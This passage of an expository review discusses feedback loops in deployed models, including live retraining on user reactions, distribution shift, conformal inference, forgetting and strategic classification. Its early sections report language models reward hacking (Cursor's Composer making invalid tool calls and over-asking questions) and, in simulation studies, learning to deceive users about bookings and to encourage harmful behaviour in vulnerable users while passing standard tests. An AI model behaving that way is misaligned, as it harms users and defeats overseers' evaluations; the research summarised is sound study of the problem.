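Cursor has gone further than Meta's experiment by retraining its coding model, Composer, on user reactions every five hours, as described earlier. In its A/B test, slightly more edits survived, slightly fewer replies were dissatisfied, and response time fell by 10.3%. All three results are the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues report them without sample sizes or intervals.

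Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make to read a file or run a command, for example. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model was never penalized for them. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This was a selective labels problem in which the model's own behavior determined which outcomes were missing. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

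In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

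Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but is also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work, so they will object, and the company can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

This seems right when users can see a failure soon enough to react. A programmer will quickly notice that a program doesn't run, but may not notice a security flaw until someone exploits it months later. Until then, the flawed edit stays in the code and the programmer has no reason to complain, so it counts as a success on both of Cursor's user measures. Cursor's own experience gives the claim limited support, since Cursor credits monitoring with catching the excess questions and doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls.

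The GPT-4o incident only partly supports the claim. OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching, but the users in its earlier A/B test had liked the new version. Feedback from the lender's borrowers would be even less help, because someone who has just received a loan with small early payments will probably be pleased with it for months.

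### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to study what happens when users reward a harmful answer. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, while other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then retrained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process with the new version.

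| Setting | What led to high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Booking | A report that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error | Lie about the booking, or steer the user away from making one |
| Advice | A harmful action that gave the user a good experience at first | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the action |
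| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. At first, every simulated user gave ratings of this kind. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users give sensible ratings and making only a minority vulnerable. The background information about the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

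Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This would be easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. The model also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

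The researchers tried two remedies. In the therapy setting, mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

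These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't show how many real users would. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward such answers, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter because a very small minority of vulnerable users was enough for the model to learn harmful behavior. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people who were checking answers to factual and coding questions.

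Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later adapted three of the four settings and tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users, half of whom were vulnerable.

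In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more in the advice and political settings, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72. The researchers trace this reversal to features of the settings, such as the model's assigned role and whether it had to infer who was vulnerable. Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful, though sycophancy scores did in the advice setting.

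The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt, which mainly reinforces what a model already tends to say. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer was more likely to enter the training data. Both studies used simulated users and models much smaller than today's leading commercial ones, so it is uncertain how the larger models would behave after similar training with real people.

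### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to wait for the real outcome in a sample of cases. The lender could offer the new payment schedule to 100 randomly chosen borrowers, keep everyone else on the old terms, and follow the 100 loans for a year. If early payment still predicted repayment as it did before, the lender would expect about 5 defaults. It should instead see about 12, which would usually be enough to reveal the problem. The trial would cost about 5,700 in expected profit, whereas moving 500 borrowers a week to the new schedule for a year would cost nearly 1.5 million.

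An audit like this still takes a year, and for some goals there may never be a clear outcome to wait for. A chatbot company can't easily find out whether a conversation was good for someone in the long run. But it can ask experts to judge a sample of conversations and keep those judgements out of the training data. If OpenAI had asked experts to rate the new GPT-4o specifically for sycophancy, it would have had a measure the update had not trained the model to improve.

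Experts are also harder to manipulate individually because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, but may have a great deal about a user. But experts are expensive, and the study by Wen and others suggests that they can be fooled. If developers compare hundreds of versions using the same expert ratings and always keep the best, they will also select for the experts' mistakes, so they need fresh cases from time to time.

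A company can also combine several signals, but how it combines them matters. Meta used a weighted mixture, in which gains in Love reactions could make up for losses in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for Love only among responses that also score highly for helpfulness. This would probably prevent most of the needless goodbyes. But it works only against failures that lower the helpfulness score, and the booking experiment shows that a model may then learn to fail in a less obvious way.

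Developers can guard against loopholes they haven't foreseen by limiting optimisation. They can give the proxy less weight, stop training early, or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Meta used a penalty of this kind and still saw reward hacking at the higher weight. Developers need audits or independent judgements to decide where to set the limit, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall.

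The lender can therefore use early payments to guide small changes to its loan terms, but it should wait for a full year of repayments before making larger ones.

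## How should a model adapt when the world changes?

If a lender must wait a year to see whether borrowers repay, its newest outcomes come from loans it made a year ago. Since then, interest rates, jobs and the mix of applicants may all have changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now applied to. The lender's own decisions cause some of this shift, but much of it has outside causes.

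### Three kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | Example at the lender | Can the lender detect it without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of applicants. People with the same record still repay as often as before. | An advertising campaign attracts younger applicants. | Yes, from the applications. |
| Label shift | The overall default rate. Defaulters and repayers each look the way they did before. | In a recession, more of the applicants are people in financial trouble. | Only if it already knows that the shift is of this kind. |
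| Concept shift | How often people with the same record repay. | Rents rise, so people on the same recorded income default more often. | No, if the applications look the same. |

A covariate shift can be obvious. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory that changed suppliers. The new materials were supposedly equivalent, but their measurements barely overlapped with those of the old materials, and engineers could see this before they knew anything about product quality.

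Label shift is harder to recognise. Suppose 10% of applicants would default, and a recent missed payment appears on the records of 40% of defaulters and 15% of repayers. Then 17.5% of all applications show a missed payment. One month, the share rises to 20%. If this is a label shift, the default rate must have doubled to 20%, because 20% of 40% plus 80% of 15% is 20%. An applicant with an estimated 95% chance of repayment would now have a chance of about 89%, just too low for a loan. If it is a covariate shift, people with a missed payment still default about 23% of the time, and the overall default rate has risen only to 10.4%. The applications are identical in the two cases, so to tell them apart the lender needs to know why the applications changed or wait for the outcomes.

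The lender can often correct for a covariate shift by giving more weight to the outcomes of past borrowers who resemble its current applicants. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method of this kind. It works only if people with the same record still behave as before and the lender can estimate very accurately how much more common each kind of applicant has become.

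Concept shift is the most dangerous kind because it may leave no trace until loans go bad. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) suggests using a model's own confidence to decide when to retrain it, provided that the confidence stays accurate as conditions change. But a typical model computes its confidence from the application alone. If the applications look the same and repayment has fallen, its confidence won't change. (The paper uses "concept drift" for any change in the data, so it's worth checking which meaning an author has in mind.)

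### How much past data to use

Suppose the lender estimates today's default rate by averaging its last $w$ outcomes. Assume for now that it sees the outcome of every decision immediately. When the default rate is near 10%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the average of $w$ outcomes has a variance of $0.09/w$. If the rate drifts steadily by $\delta$ per decision, the outcomes are on average $w/2$ decisions old, which makes the estimate wrong by $\delta w/2$. The expected squared error is therefore

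$$\frac{0.09}{w} + \left(\frac{\delta w}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term falls as the window gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$w^* = \left(\frac{0.18}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the default rate drifts by one percentage point per 10,000 decisions, the best window is about 5,600 cases, or less than six weeks of applications, and the typical error is about 0.5 points. If it drifts ten times faster, the best window is about 1,200 cases and the typical error is about 1.1 points.

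The lender doesn't know how fast the drift is, so the choice of window also depends on how much error a wrong guess adds. Using a window of 1,200 cases when drift is slow raises the typical error from 0.5 to 0.9 points, while using a window of 5,600 when drift is fast raises it from 1.1 to 2.8. In this example, the lender should lean towards the shorter window.

Discounting, which gives each older case slightly less weight than the next, involves the same trade-off. If every case counts 0.9996 times as much as the one after it, the weighted average age of the cases is about 2,500 cases, and the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 5,000. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) tests discounting in a bandit that chooses how graphics processors exchange data. Discounting reduced losses several-fold when conditions changed and added less than 0.2 percentage points to the loss when they didn't. The researchers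 tried 18 discount rates under stable, suddenly changing and gradually changing conditions. They judged each rate by how close it came to the best result in each condition, because if they had averaged the losses across conditions, the large losses under change would have hidden the small losses from forgetting in stable periods.

Neither method suits conditions that return. A six-week window in November contains no data from the previous December. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) examines when a learner can benefit from reusing such data. One of its tests replays variations from a recorded series of server loads, with three conditions that the researchers set to return at irregular times. The test therefore can't show how often real conditions repeat closely enough for old data to help. A lender would also have difficulty judging whether a new recession was similar enough to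 the last one for the old data to be useful.

### Why delay can matter more than the algorithm

The lender actually waits 12 months for each outcome, during which it makes about 52,000 decisions. With a delay of $D$ decisions, the expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{0.09}{w} + \delta^2\left(D + \frac{w}{2}\right)^2.$$

Even under the slower drift, the newest outcome is 5.2 percentage points out of date. If defaults have been rising, an applicant who the lender thinks has a 92% chance of repaying really has an 86.8% chance, so the lender expects to make 20 on the loan but loses 32 on average.

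Shortening the window to account for the delay barely helps. The best length falls from 5,600 cases to about 1,300, but this reduces the typical error only from 5.5 points to 5.3. Under the faster drift, the newest outcomes would be 52 points out of date. A default rate could hardly move in one direction for that long, but the lender's estimate would clearly be useless.

One response is for the lender to fit a straight line to a year of outcomes and project it forward to today. If the drift is steady, the typical error is only about 0.7 points. But if defaults stopped rising just after the newest outcomes, the projection would be 5.2 points too high, and the lender would turn away many people who would have repaid.

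Another option is to use earlier signals. A result available after three months is only 13,000 decisions old, which reduces the error from the slower drift to 1.3 points, but using it as a proxy for the final outcome has risks.

*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes a factory system with the same problem. It predicts quality in sintering, a process that fuses ore for steelmaking, and its newest cases usually have no verified outcomes yet. It therefore trains on the recent outcomes that have arrived and on older cases whose inputs resemble the current ones. The lender could do the same with old loans, but those loans would show how similar people used to repay, which doesn't help after a concept shift.

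### How often to update

An operator can adjust a model a little at a time or retrain it completely. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) distinguishes full retraining on a fixed schedule from retraining that starts when performance falls or a statistical test detects a change.

Triggers avoid needless updates, but they need careful design. If the lender tests for a change every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change, on top of the year the lender already waits.

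*AdaptLSTM* (2026) compares never updating, always updating and selectively updating a model that forecasts the load on cloud computers. Selective updating achieved 54% of the improvement from always updating, with 20% of the computation. On a second dataset with more severe drift, it achieved about 96% of the improvement. The ranking was the same in all ten runs of the main test, but every run used the same data with the same artificial drift, so the experiment gives little idea of how the three schedules would compare elsewhere.

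Even one update can make an old model much more accurate. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) started with a model trained on vehicle repairs from 2013 to 2020. After further training on the first four months of 2021, the model's accuracy in predicting how long repairs would take over the next four months rose from 19.55% to 34.08%. About two-thirds of its predictions were still wrong, and the study didn't compare update schedules.

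These results don't justify frequent updates in credit or medicine. Updating a cloud forecast mainly takes computing time, but an updated hospital model can be worse than the one it replaces, as in the earlier simulation of successful alerts. Some changes are also too large for routine updates. Gazi and colleagues point out that in digital health, both the variables and the relationships between them can change within a few years. A model can't learn to use a measurement that its designers never gave it, so people have to redesign the system from time to time.

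### Adaptive conformal inference

Any forecast may be out of date, so the lender might want a range around it that shows how wrong it could be. Suppose the lender forecasts each day what share of its current borrowers will miss a payment the next day, and wants the true share to fall outside the range on only 10% of days.

Conformal inference builds the range from past errors. Suppose the lender has recorded 99 of them. If the order of the days makes no difference, the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. The lender uses that past error as its margin on each side of the forecast.

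In a recession the order does matter, because recent errors are larger. Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, responds to misses by widening the range. On day $t$, it builds the range for a miss rate of $\alpha_t$, and then updates this level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next range. A hit raises it from 0.10 to 0.105, which narrows the next range slightly.

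Nine hits raise the level by exactly as much as one miss lowers it, so it can stay in place only if about one day in ten is a miss. It can't drift away indefinitely either. Below zero, the range becomes unlimited and always contains the outcome, which pushes the level back up. Above one, the range is empty and always misses, which pushes the level down. From this, Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ days

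$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For the lender, the right-hand side is $19/T$, so the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9% after 1,000 days but could still be as high as 29% after 100 days. Like Hedge's guarantee, this guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks. It did well for all of them, and they highlight four for which a fixed level clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. They also simulated election-night forecasts of the 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, with results arriving from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped whenever a new time zone began to report, while the adaptive method's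 coverage stayed close to 90%.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the ranges are useful. A system that gave an unlimited range on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth would meet the 10% target exactly. The method also doesn't improve the forecasts, so a poor model will need wide ranges.

It also doesn't guarantee the same coverage for every group. If the lender used it for individual applicants, it could miss for 5% of a group that makes up four-fifths of them and for 30% of everyone else, and still average 10%. It could also miss far too often throughout a recession and make up for this by missing less often in good years. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage stays near the target at most times if conditions change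 slowly, but this result relies on extra assumptions that they don't expect to hold exactly in practice.

The basic method also needs each outcome before the next forecast. Daily missed payments meet this requirement, but with final loan outcomes the lender would make about 52,000 predictions before the first correction. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem.

### Catastrophic forgetting

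A window deliberately drops old data because they are out of date, but a neural network can also lose knowledge that is still correct. If the lender updates its model for three months using only business loans, the updates change weights that the model also uses for personal loans, and nothing in the training penalises errors on personal loans. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen, and also Ratcliff, showed that simple networks forget a great deal even after training on a small amount of new data, although Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that the effects of many small weight changes on old knowledge might cancel out.

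*Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) lists five families of remedies. The simplest is replay, which mixes some old cases into each update. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) describes replay for models that inspect products, and *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) adapts it to data in tables, where lenders usually keep their records.

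Regularisation doesn't require the old cases. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before, so that the model minimises

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ was for the old cases and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model can't learn anything new. Other remedies alter the training procedure, learn general features that need little change, or give each task its own parameters.

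Keeping tasks separate can work well when only one of them has changed. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests a forecasting system that learns by revising written guidance rather than the model's weights. Guidance based on 2024 data still worked for commodities and currencies in 2025 and 2026, but failed for search trends after the search data changed. Updating the guidance fixed the search forecasts but made the others slightly worse. The best result came from using the new guidance only for search trends. Because the guidance is text, the researchers could also see exactly which rules an update had deleted.

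*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) provides a larger test, using five years of data from the manufacturer Bosch on 25 product configurations. It studied models that support decisions about machine maintenance. New configurations kept entering production while older ones remained in use, and the machines generated too much data for Bosch to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Feuerriegel combined continual learning, which aims to add new knowledge without losing the old, with robust optimisation. Continual learning predicted better than baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning, online learning methods and a separate model for each configuration. It also reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines.

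This is good evidence that forgetting can be expensive in a real business, although the figure comes from experiments on Bosch's data and the actual savings may differ. Continual learning isn't always the best choice in a factory. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports that a method with no training beat every other approach in its benchmark for spotting defective products, using a fraction of the computation. The winning method is the paper's own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

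Forgetting is a smaller risk for the lender than for Bosch. The lender's 52,000 applications a year would fit easily on a laptop, so it can retrain on old and new loans together and give the old ones less weight where conditions have changed.

### Fast adaptation also follows noise and attackers

Windows, discount rates and step sizes all control how strongly recent data affect a model. Gibbs and Candès describe their step size as a tradeoff between adaptability and stability, and prove that, under their assumptions, the best step size is larger when the shifts are larger. But an operator sees only the data, which may have changed because the world changed, by chance, or because of an attack.

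With a window of 100 outcomes, chance alone moves the lender's estimated default rate by about three percentage points. With a window of 5,600, it moves the estimate by only 0.4 points. A longer window also reduces the effect of false data. If someone changes 60 recorded defaults to repayments, the estimate falls by five points with a window of 1,200 and by about one point with a window of 5,600. The 1,200-outcome window follows fast drift better, but it gives the attacker nearly five times as much influence.

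An attacker can also stop a model from adapting. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss, 2026) shows that manipulated data can make a neural network forget what it knew and become worse at learning from later data, including unseen data. Such an attack is hard to detect because the model may still perform normally when developers test the current update. A low learning rate might not prevent this, so the operator also needs to check the feedback itself.

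Because a bad loan costs the lender far more than a wrongly refused one, the lender can raise its approval cutoff quickly when defaults seem to be rising and wait for more evidence before lowering it when they seem to be falling. This limits what a fraudster can gain from false repayments, but false reports of defaults could quickly shut out honest applicants. The lender would also still need to make some trial loans below the higher cutoff to learn when to lower it.

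## How do people change their behaviour to get the decision they want?

Once people know what a model rewards, some will change the information it receives about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that uses the number of books in a family's home to help choose its pupils. The number predicts success at school quite well, but parents who learn that it matters can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Loan applicants can similarly move money between accounts before they apply. This is a form of performative prediction in which each person acts to improve their own result.

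### A cut-off that people can reach

Hardt and colleagues treat strategic classification as a game with two moves. The learner publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. The learner's goal is to classify people by their original features.

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600, the score at which 90% of borrowers repay. Approval is worth 5 to an applicant, and each 10 points of score costs 1 to gain. Assume for now that raising the score doesn't improve the applicant's ability to repay. Anyone less than 50 points short will raise their score to 600. An applicant with a score of 560 spends 4 to gain 5, while one with 540 would have to spend 6 and so doesn't try.

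Each week, 100 applicants have true scores between 600 and 650, and 92% of them repay. Another 100 have true scores between 550 and 600, and 87% of them repay. The lender earns 2,000 on the first group but loses 3,000 on the second, which it never meant to approve. If it raises the cut-off to 650, only the stronger group can afford to reach it, so the lender is back to earning 2,000. But these 100 qualified applicants now have to spend money to reach the cut-off. If their scores are evenly spread, they spend 2.5 each on average, half of what the loan is worth to them.

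This works only if everyone faces the same costs. If some applicants can gain 10 points at a cost of 0.5, they can raise their scores by 100 points, and a cut-off of 650 lets in people with a true score of 550. A cut-off of 700 keeps them out, but it also rejects qualified applicants who face the full cost and have true scores below 650. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, credit Frankel and Kartik with showing how such differences "muddle" the link between what people do and what they are like.

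The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for costs like the lender's, where each set of features has a price and people pay the difference to move to a more expensive set. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case.

### Gaming and real improvement

A higher score can also reflect a real change. Suppose two loan applicants each raise their score from 560 to 600. One pays off a debt, which leaves her more money to repay the new loan. The other borrows from a cousin for a week so that his bank balance looks larger. Only the first has become more likely to repay. Researchers call what the second did "gaming".

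The lender can't tell from past loan records which changes make people more likely to repay. The records may show that people with large balances repay more often, but not what happens when someone increases their balance to get a loan. The lender could test whether a change causes better repayment by running an experiment. For example, it could help a random half of its borrowers pay off other debts and compare how often the two halves repay.

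If the improvement is real, a strict rule works well. Suppose the lender isn't sure whether people need a score of 600 or 620 to be good borrowers. If it chooses 620, everyone who raises their score to the cut-off will be a good borrower. If it chooses 600 and the right answer is 620, some people will stop improving too early. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, prove several results along these lines. A strict rule can require extra effort from people who are already qualified, but Sharma and Sun don't count this as an error. If people were gaming their scores instead of improving, a cut-off of 620 would still let in those with a true score just above 570.

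*Online Learning with Improving Agents* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) shows that when people really improve, the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes is never higher than when nobody can change, and is sometimes far lower. But the learner in this model sees each person's original features before choosing a rule, whereas a lender usually sees an application only after the applicant has prepared it.

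Whether people game a decision or improve also depends on how often someone checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who gains 1 if she is approved, but loses 1 instead if the lender catches her lying. Earning a real credential reduces her payoff by 0.6, while inventing assets reduces it by 0.2. With a 5% chance of detection, her expected payoff is 0.7 from lying and 0.4 from earning the credential, so she lies. With a 40% chance, the expected payoff from lying falls to 0, so she earns the credential.

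At 20%, the two cost the same, so the lender has little reason to check much more often than that. Checks sometimes accuse honest people, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when the lender checks just often enough to stop the gaming. They also point out that applicants care only about the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone will prefer frequent checks with mild ones. These results are purely theoretical.

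### Learning from altered features

In the examples so far, the lender more or less knew which scores were good enough. An online learner must learn this from features that people have already changed in response to its current rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) shows that Halving, a standard method, can then fail completely.

Halving keeps a list of candidate rules and decides by majority vote. After each mistake, it deletes the rules that voted for the wrong answer. If one rule on the list is perfect and nobody alters their features, each mistake removes at least half of the list, so a learner that starts with 1,000 rules makes at most nine mistakes.

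Now suppose an applicant can obtain any one of ten documents, and each of ten candidate rules approves only people with a different one of them. Whichever document a good applicant brings, nine of the ten rules would reject her, so the majority vote would too. She therefore has no reason to get one and arrives with none. The lender rejects her and finds out that this was a mistake. But each rule, used on its own, would have approved her, because she would have brought the document it required. The lender can't delete any of the rules, so it will make the same mistake with every similar applicant.

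The solution is to approve more readily. Suppose each person can switch to at most $\Delta$ other sets of features. The learner approves a set of features if at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the remaining rules do. After a wrong approval, it deletes the rules that approve those features. After a wrong rejection, it knows that the person hasn't altered anything, because nothing within reach would have helped. It therefore deletes every rule that rejects all the features she could have had. Each mistake removes at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the rules, so with $N$ rules at the start

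$$\text{mistakes} \le (\Delta+2)\ln N.$$

With 1,000 rules and ten alternatives per person, this allows up to 82 mistakes, compared with up to nine when nobody can alter anything. Much of the increase is unavoidable. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that in some problems any learner that makes no random choices can be wrong at least $\Delta-1$ times, where $\Delta$ is the number of alternatives per person. If even the best rule makes mistakes, such a learner can make $\Delta$ times as many as that rule.

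### What random choices change

Choosing the rule at random can remove this multiplier, but only if people see which rule was drawn before they respond. If they know only the probabilities, they can aim for the features with the best odds of approval, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that the learner may still make $\Delta/2$ times as many mistakes as the best rule. If the learner announces the rule it drew, average regret can go to zero. The learner can achieve this by occasionally announcing that everyone will be approved. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can calculate how each candidate rule would have done.

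Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) improve on this in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reaching a regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same rate as when people can't alter their features. When one of the rules is perfect, they find that randomness reduces mistakes over short periods, but over long ones it can't improve on the worst-case minimum that already applied to learners without it. Their methods require a full list of the alterations people could make. Without one, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules.

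This would be expensive for the lender. With 1,000 rules and 52,000 applications a year, one of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms would approve everyone about 1.2% of the time, or about 600 loans a year. If 80% of all applicants would repay, the lender would lose about 60,000 on these loans. The lender would also have to tell those applicants in advance, because a surprise approval would come after they had altered their features. Promising approval might well attract people who intend to default.

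### When rejections also hide the outcome

The mistake bounds above assume that the learner finds out whether a rejected person was qualified, but the lender never does. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this one-sided feedback together with gaming. Its main method raises the cut-off by as much as people can alter their scores, then learns only from people who score strictly above it.

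In the lender's case, applicants who pay to reach 650 will stop there, because more points would cost more and gain them nothing. A score of 670 is therefore genuine, while a score of exactly 650 could belong to someone whose true score is 600. Suppose people with a genuine 650 repay 94% of the time. Everyone from the 600–650 group now reports 650, and only 92% of them repay, so a lender that learned from these loans would underestimate how often people with a genuine 650 repay. Harris and colleagues show that more data doesn't correct this kind of error if a constant share of people alter their features.

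Discarding the doubtful cases can leave little to learn from. In one model, each applicant is a point on a sphere of radius 1 and can move a limited distance. If that distance is 0.5 and applicants are evenly spread, about 6% of them provide usable data when the lender records ten features, and about 1% when it records twenty. The regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features. The lender can avoid this factor by approving everyone for an initial period and then fixing its rule, but the regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$.

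The guarantee is much weaker if applicants can arrive in the worst possible order. With ten features, the regret bound then grows like $T^{11/12}$, so doubling the number of decisions $T$ lowers the bound on average regret by only 6%, compared with 29% when the regret bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

The main method also assumes that the lender knows how far people can alter their features, that applicants are varied, and that expected profit is a linear function of their true features. The last assumption matters most here because the lender gets no clean data on applicants between 600 and 650 and has to extend the pattern it sees above 650. If repayment drops sharply below 650, the lender will approve people it should reject.

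### Should the lender keep its rule secret?

Keeping a lending rule secret may not stop people from gaming it. Hardt and colleagues argue that rules can leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. A lender may also have a legal duty to give reasons for its decisions.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that keeping the rule secret can increase the learner's mistakes. In their model, people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might look at a university's earlier admission cut-offs. If the rule is published, someone with no chance of approval doesn't change her features, so the learner knows that a rejected person's features are genuine. If the rule is secret, she may change them and still be rejected, and the learner can't tell what they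 were before. If up to $k$ different sets of features can end up looking the same, the learner may make about $k$ times as many mistakes.

The learner can also make more mistakes because people remember and respond to rules it has dropped. If each older rule counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the number of mistakes can be about ten times as high. These are worst-case results for a learner that makes no random choices, and they assume that a perfect rule exists. They show that secrecy can backfire, but not how often it does.

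In a field experiment in Kenya, keeping the decision rule secret did help keep it accurate. Björkegren and colleagues built a phone app that imitated those of digital lenders, which use people's phone records to decide how much to lend. They offered 1,557 participants money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rule worked, the accuracy of standard models fell by 23% on average.

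The researchers also built models that took into account how hard each behaviour was to change. These lost only about 8% when participants knew the rule, so secrecy was worth much less to someone with a better model. The experiment may overstate the benefit of secrecy, because it compared full disclosure with rules that were still secret, whereas a real lender's rule could leak over several years.

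### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

Most of this theory assumes that people know the rule and satisfy it with the least effort. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh tested this assumption in user studies (*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, 2024). People tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They did worse when there were more features or when the weights were very uneven. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

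Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can leave a firm worse off than if everyone had responded perfectly. The mistakes make people worse at gaming, but qualified people make them too. A qualified applicant with a true score of 610 might spend her money on the wrong feature, reach only 630, and miss a cut-off of 650.

In the earlier example, the better cut-off depends on how many people respond to it. Suppose only a share $r$ of the people who could profitably reach the cut-off do so. With a cut-off of 600, the lender earns $2{,}000 - 3{,}000r$ a week from the two groups. With a cut-off of 650, it earns $2{,}000r$. The higher cut-off is better only if $r$ is above 40%. If just 20% of people respond, the lender earns 1,400 with the lower cut-off and 400 with the higher one, so it would do better to ignore the gaming. The lender can roughly estimate $r$ from how many applications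 pile up exactly at the cut-off, although some of those applicants may have really improved.

### Spam and payment fraud

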